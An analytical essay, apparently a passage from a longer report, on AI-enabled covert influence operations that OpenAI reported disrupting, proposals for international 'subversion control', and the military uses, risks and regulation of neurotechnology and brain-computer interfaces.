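OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT. In the first, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians, and they produced much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

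The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators put the names of seven invented Western journalists on nearly 100 articles, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported. About a dozen outlets carried the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media in bulk, but Antoniuk reports that these seemed to attract little attention. The comments were the part of the operation closest to the brief's forecast of automated influence, and apparently the least successful.

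Both operations used AI to save work in fairly traditional campaigns, a pattern that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had already described in February. The same update covered a Chinese effort to suppress dissent, which the company called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). This suggests that money and organisation still matter a great deal. But OpenAI can only report campaigns that use its products and that it detects, so it might have missed a cheaper or more effective one.

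On this evidence, AI has made persuasive material much cheaper to produce and can change people's minds once they are talking to it, but there is little sign yet that it has made subversion a reliable alternative to force. The case for international rules therefore depends more on preventing a future problem than on stopping one that is already severe.

### Existing law and the incentive to act first

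Rickli and colleagues argue that existing law would not cover even a successful campaign. International humanitarian law and arms control treaties define terms such as "attack" and "weapon" through physical force, territory and visible damage. A campaign that secretly persuades people not to vote injures nobody and destroys nothing, so it falls outside these definitions even if it changes who governs a country.

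The paper describes the result as a legal, normative and ethical vacuum, which is somewhat too strong. Customary international law forbids states from coercing one another over matters such as their choice of government. But persuading people by deceit is not clearly coercion, so much of the gap is real.

They also expect cognitive warfare to make relations between states less stable by favouring offence over defence and encouraging "first use". A government may not know that a campaign against it is under way, and a state that runs one risks little because it can deny responsibility, especially if it works through surrogates. Its rivals can never be sure that they aren't already under attack, so they have a reason to start campaigns of their own.

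The comparison with a military first strike is limited, because an influence campaign leaves the victim able to respond. Secrecy and deniability give states more reason to run such campaigns constantly than to rush into one during a crisis. Constant low-level interference would still damage trust between states, but it would be less likely to start a war suddenly.

### What subversion control would involve

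The brief's main proposal is "subversion control", a counterpart to arms control. States would agree on rules of responsible behaviour, red lines, bans and non-binding norms that limit subversion and the technologies behind it. The authors make four other recommendations:

- States should build societal resilience, starting with lessons in basic schooling about how online information can mislead people.
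- They should regulate the enabling technologies internationally, especially AI and neurotechnology.
- Researchers should study cognitive warfare and define what counts as an "attack", a "weapon" or an "injury" in it.
- Governments should monitor new technology and try to anticipate its effects, with help from people who understand both the science and the politics.

States would have to define an attack before they could ban it. A definition based on effects would be nearly useless because the effects are so hard to measure. One based on content, such as false or divisive messages from abroad, would threaten ordinary journalism and political argument. Mantellassi warned in his 2020 article that aggressive control of social media could set a precedent for censorship. Authoritarian governments would probably welcome a broad treaty, since they could call critical foreign reporting subversion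 and claim international support for blocking it.

A rule against deception by governments would be safer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their true identity or intentions. Intentions are too vague for a treaty, but states could promise not to pose as another country's citizens, journalists or researchers to influence its politics. This rule would prohibit the Social Research Center and the seven invented journalists but allow Zelensky's speeches and openly state-funded broadcasters. Private citizens could still speak anonymously. To protect speech, the rule would leave a lot of dishonest propaganda legal.

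Verification would be harder than in arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but a language model that writes propaganda looks the same as one that writes advertisements, and it may run on a laptop. States would have to rely on tracing campaigns after they had started. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped connect Russia with campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. Operators who ran an open model on their own computers would leave no such record with a company. Accused governments could also dismiss evidence from an American firm.

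These problems make a binding ban unlikely to work soon, though a narrower norm could still give governments an agreed basis for exposing and punishing operations they can trace. Societal resilience is more practical for now, because a state can build it without its adversaries' consent. The quick exposure of the fake Zelensky video is an example of such resilience. Better fakes will be harder to recognise, so a fast and trusted official response will matter more than the public's ability to spot them.

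## Military neurotechnology and its convergence with AI

The brief on cognitive warfare called on states to regulate neurotechnology. Mantellassi co-wrote two papers on the technology itself, one four months before the brief and one two years after it. *Neurotechnologies* (Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi, 2023) argued that governments needed rules for the whole field before its products became common. It dealt mostly with medical and consumer devices and gave armed forces only a few paragraphs. The 2025 primer, by Mantellassi and Madziwa, is mainly about armed forces.

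The technology had since advanced. Chavarriaga and colleagues reported that Meta had stopped its research on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain activity into commands for a device, because a product seemed too far away. In September 2025 Meta launched glasses that the wearer controls with a "Neural Band", a wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles.

The claims about military neurotechnology later became more cautious. The 2023 paper suggested that neurotechnology could be the only way for human soldiers to stay relevant as war speeds up. Mantellassi and Madziwa later attribute a similar view to other writers, describe military use as still at a very early stage, and call for research into which devices have real military value.

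### How the technology works

Methods of sensing brain activity include electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses a large scanner to infer activity from oxygen in the blood. Stimulation uses electricity, magnetism, ultrasound or light to change how nerve cells behave. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes placed deep inside it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a machine, and a two-way BCI can also send signals back to the brain.

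Invasive devices sit inside the skull, close to the nerve cells, so they record clearly. But implanting them requires risky surgery, and they can move afterwards. Wearable devices avoid surgery but get a weaker, blurrier signal through the skull and scalp. Some newer implants reach the brain through a blood vessel, much as a stent reaches the heart.

AI makes recordings of brain activity usable. A machine-learning program is trained on signals recorded while a person does or imagines known things, and it learns which signals match which actions or thoughts. Grand-Clément and colleagues, in UNIDIR's report on its 2025 conference, mention systems that can describe what a person has seen or turn inner speech into words. They also describe decoding speech with non-invasive devices, but the two studies they cite for this used implanted electrodes. The study of what people had seen used an fMRI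 scanner. The most impressive decoding therefore still needs surgery or a room-sized scanner, and neither suits a healthy soldier in the field.

### Steering a drone with a BCI

Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a BCI as a chain that records brain activity, processes it with AI, transmits the result and operates a device. Suppose a pilot with an EEG headset wants a drone to turn left:

1. **Recording:** The pilot imagines moving their left hand, which slightly changes the electrical rhythm over the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up this change along with blinks, clenched muscles and interference from nearby equipment.
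2. **Decoding:** Software filters the signal, compares it with earlier recordings of the same pilot and chooses the likeliest command. It can choose wrongly or react to a passing thought. A longer sample improves the guess but delays the turn.
3. **Transmission:** A radio link carries the command to the drone. An enemy can jam the link, and an attacker who gets into the system can insert a false command.
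4. **Action:** The drone's own software turns "left" into motor settings. If the drone is partly autonomous, it may also choose the route.
5. **Feedback:** The pilot watches the result on video and corrects it. If the picture arrives late, the pilot corrects for a position the drone has already left.

If a decoder were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten commands in a row right only about 35% of the time. Errors are more serious when a pilot launches a strike than when a patient moves a cursor, because a strike cannot be undone.

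Grand-Clément and colleagues report that people can already pilot a drone and a four-legged robot with a commercial wearable brain-computer interface (BCI), and the conference included a demonstration by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab. But they also call such BCIs "slow, noisy and inaccurate", and they give no figures for the accuracy or delay of the drone flights. The demonstration shows that brain signals can control a machine, which is much easier than controlling it better than a joystick does. A BCI also doesn't protect a drone from jamming, the main reason for the move towards autonomous drones in Ukraine, because the pilot still needs a radio link.

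### Demonstrated and speculative uses

Mantellassi and Madziwa list possible uses in combat, training, healthcare and intelligence. As evidence, they cite examples ranging from treatments that already help patients to ideas that nobody has tried.

| Use | What researchers have shown | What remains speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Treating injured soldiers | Paralysed patients have used computers through BCIs | Routine treatment of post-traumatic stress with brain stimulation |
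| Operating drones | People have flown single drones with a wearable | Directing swarms in combat |
| Monitoring strain | EEG reflected workload in an experiment with army drivers | Continuous monitoring of troops in battle |
| Improving performance | Stimulation has temporarily improved memory and attention | Lasting gains that help in combat |
| Selecting recruits | A 2004 US Air Force study found that fMRI might predict who tires easily | Reliable brain profiles for assigning jobs |
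| Interrogation | Studies have linked some brain activity to deception | Detecting lies by an unwilling prisoner |
| Silent communication | Researchers have sent simple signals between brains | Soldiers exchanging orders this way |
| Controlling soldiers | No comparable demonstration | Commanders changing a soldier's emotions or decisions through an implant |

Much of the evidence on military neurotechnology concerns funding rather than results. In 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced work on using electrical stimulation to speed up training, and in 2019 it funded six approaches to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that need no surgery. Such programmes show what an armed force wants, but many never produce equipment that soldiers use.

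Mantellassi and Madziwa call the control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Grand-Clément and colleagues expect the first realistic uses to be in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and think special forces would probably be the first to use any devices in operations. This sequence is more convincing because a slow device is acceptable in a clinic or classroom but often not in combat.

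Early uses away from the battlefield can also do harm. A recruit could lose a career because of an unreliable brain profile, and an interrogator might trust a lie detector that doesn't work. Laboratory tests on volunteers told to lie are a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a frightened prisoner. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states ban the coercive use of brain-based lie detection in the justice system, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The recommendation does not bind governments, and a ban that applies to courts and police might not cover military interrogation.

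### Human control over weapons

Mantellassi and Madziwa sort the dangers into eight categories: safety and security, human control over weapons, surveillance and manipulation, law, human rights, convergence with AI, an arms race, and the spread of devices to criminals and terrorists. They don't rank the categories, and they leave a full risk assessment to later research.

Control over weapons is the category most specific to war. Supporters argue that BCIs could strengthen human control. A person cannot follow dozens of drones and type instructions to each one, so the drones' software has to make many of the decisions. If a BCI let the operator absorb more information and give orders faster, the operator could make some of those decisions instead.

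Mantellassi and Madziwa stress the opposite possibility, that faster exchange between person and machine leaves less time to think and gives the algorithm more influence. Someone who thinks about pressing a button can still decide not to. With a brain-computer interface (BCI), software has to judge whether brain activity was a decision or only a thought about one. Armies could require physical confirmation before any attack, but this would give up much of the speed that made the BCI attractive.

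Convergence with AI makes the problem harder because one AI system may select the information that reaches the operator while another decodes the operator's response. Human oversight is useful mainly because the human can notice when the machine is wrong, and this arrangement weakens that check. With a two-way brain-computer interface, the operator might not even be able to tell the machine's input from their own thoughts.

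Neurotechnology also shares common faults of AI, such as bias. Chavarriaga and colleagues warned in 2023 that most brain research comes from rich countries and that neuroscientists poorly understand differences between men and women, so a decoder may work less well for some users. In an army, the same headset could misread one soldier's commands more often than another's. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that people tend to treat brain data as inherently accurate, which makes such errors harder to challenge.

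### Who is responsible

If a drone under BCI control kills civilians, investigators would have to find out whether the pilot intended the attack, the decoder misread the pilot, the drone's software chose the wrong target or an adversary interfered. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a device that can influence a soldier's mental state makes both harder to establish. Such a device also complicates a soldier's duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order.

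Commanders might become easier to hold responsible. The law can punish a commander who should have known that subordinates were about to commit crimes and did nothing. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that a commander who receives live data on soldiers' stress and exhaustion will find it harder to claim they did not know. That would improve accountability if the data were reliable. If they were not, commanders could be blamed for ignoring false alarms, or come to prefer not collecting the data.

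Implants could also make it harder to protect prisoners. The law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, provided they stop taking part in hostilities. A captured soldier with a hidden implant might still be able to call in a strike, and captors who feared this could treat every soldier with an implant as a permanent threat. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that soldiers should be able to switch their devices off and a third party should be able to verify that they are off. The danger is remote with current devices, but designers would have to build in the switch long before a war.

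### Soldiers' consent and privacy

Voluntary consent is hard to ensure in an organisation that depends on obedience. A soldier may be formally free to refuse an implant but fear losing a promotion or a place in the unit. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that recruits from disadvantaged backgrounds may face particular pressure or find the incentives hard to turn down.

The consequences can last beyond military service. Chavarriaga and colleagues reported that deep brain stimulation has had side effects on patients' personality and sense of self. Nobody knows how healthy soldiers would cope with losing an enhancement they had relied on for years. Some would also depend on a company to maintain a device in their head. Users of Second Sight's visual implant lost that support when the company got into financial trouble.

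Armies already monitor soldiers more closely than employers monitor civilians, but brain data could reveal stress, attention and emotional reactions that a soldier never chose to report. The data would also attract spies, since an enemy who stole them might learn which commanders make poor decisions when tired. Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the popular term "brain hacking" for such attacks because the attacker breaks into a connected device, not a brain. The distinction matters because ordinary cybersecurity, such as encryption, can protect a device.

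### Neurorights and UNESCO's recommendation

In 2017 two groups of researchers, one in Zurich and one in the United States, proposed "neurorights", new human rights that would protect the mind. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. When Chavarriaga and colleagues wrote, Chile's congress was also considering a bill to regulate all neurotechnology like medical devices and to treat brain data like an organ, so that nobody could buy or sell it.

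Critics objected that terms such as "free will" and "mental integrity" are too vague for a court, and that a strict reading of "mental integrity" could even stop brain surgery. Chile's Supreme Court has since enforced the protection in at least one case, when it ordered the EEG headset maker Emotiv in August 2023 to delete a former senator's brain data. That case concerned a consumer product, so it is weak evidence of how judges would treat a military programme.

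Chavarriaga and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected neurorights. They concluded that laws should be flexible enough to change with the technology, and recommended combining treaties, national laws, technical standards and ethical guidance. They also wanted governments to coordinate these rules with those on AI and bioweapons.

UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology was still a draft when Mantellassi and Madziwa cited it. Member states adopted the final text as non-binding guidance in November 2025, according to UN News (2025). UNESCO's guide to the text says that workers must opt in freely and be able to opt out at any time, and that employers must not use brain data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. An army that applied the same standard would have to let soldiers stop wearing monitoring headsets during a deployment. Few armies would accept that without an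 exception for operations, but armies could follow the standard in recruitment, training and research.

### Options in arms control

Mantellassi and Madziwa discuss four ways in which neurotechnology could enter arms control, beginning with those they consider most urgent:

- **Export controls** could keep the riskiest devices or components from dangerous buyers. The US Commerce Department has asked companies for their views on controlling BCIs, and the EU has worked on controls of its own.
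- **Talks on cybersecurity** could cover attacks on connected neurotechnology, which diplomats have not yet examined as a question of international security.
- **Talks on military AI and autonomous weapons** could consider what human control means when a person gives commands through a BCI.
- **The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions** already cover toxic agents that act on the brain. In 2021 the members of the chemical convention decided that police use of aerosolised chemicals acting on the central nervous system was inconsistent with it.

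They favour the first option most clearly, calling it "a key policy goal" to explore which technologies need controls. But they warn that controls must specify which devices they cover and must not keep medical equipment from patients. They mostly describe the other three options, and consider an entirely new process premature.

Each existing forum has gaps. A device that disrupts the brain with magnetic pulses uses no toxic substance, so the two conventions would probably not cover it. BCIs could be added more easily to the talks on autonomous weapons, but participants have struggled for years to agree on human control even without considering BCIs.

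Grand-Clément and colleagues propose that diplomats monitor science more closely, connect disarmament with the UN's human rights work, check how well existing forums could handle neurotechnology, and help poorer states take part. They also suggest that states voluntarily report research with military potential. Mantellassi moderated the conference session on military risks, but the report mainly summarises what speakers said, so the proposals may not reflect his own preferences. Voluntary reporting would be cheap and could start soon, though states would probably leave out their most sensitive projects.

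### Is it too early for rules?

Mantellassi and Madziwa's own work lends support to the objection that military neurotechnology is too immature to regulate. They expect three obstacles to keep hampering reliable use of the advanced devices: limited components, the degradation of implants and their signals in the body, and scientists' incomplete understanding of the brain. Rules written now could target weapons that never work and hold back effective treatments.

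They reply that military interest is growing while almost all existing initiatives concern civilian use. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue more directly for acting early, saying that states can agree on limits more easily before they have invested heavily. The fear of falling behind rivals, already seen in military AI, strengthens this argument. But Grand-Clément and colleagues also warn against basing rules on exaggerated risks.

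The technology's immaturity is a good argument against a treaty on neuroweapons, which would have to define devices that don't exist, but not against rules on consent and data. An experimental implant can injure a soldier and a headset can leak private information even if neither has any military value.

Other critics say existing law is enough, because courts can apply the rights to privacy and freedom of thought to new devices, and humanitarian law covers an attack whether the pilot uses a joystick or a BCI. Mantellassi and his co-authors accept much of this. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that states party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, and that this duty would extend to BCIs used in attacks. Applying that law is harder, because reviewers have no agreed test for whether a decoded brain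 signal counts as a human decision to attack.
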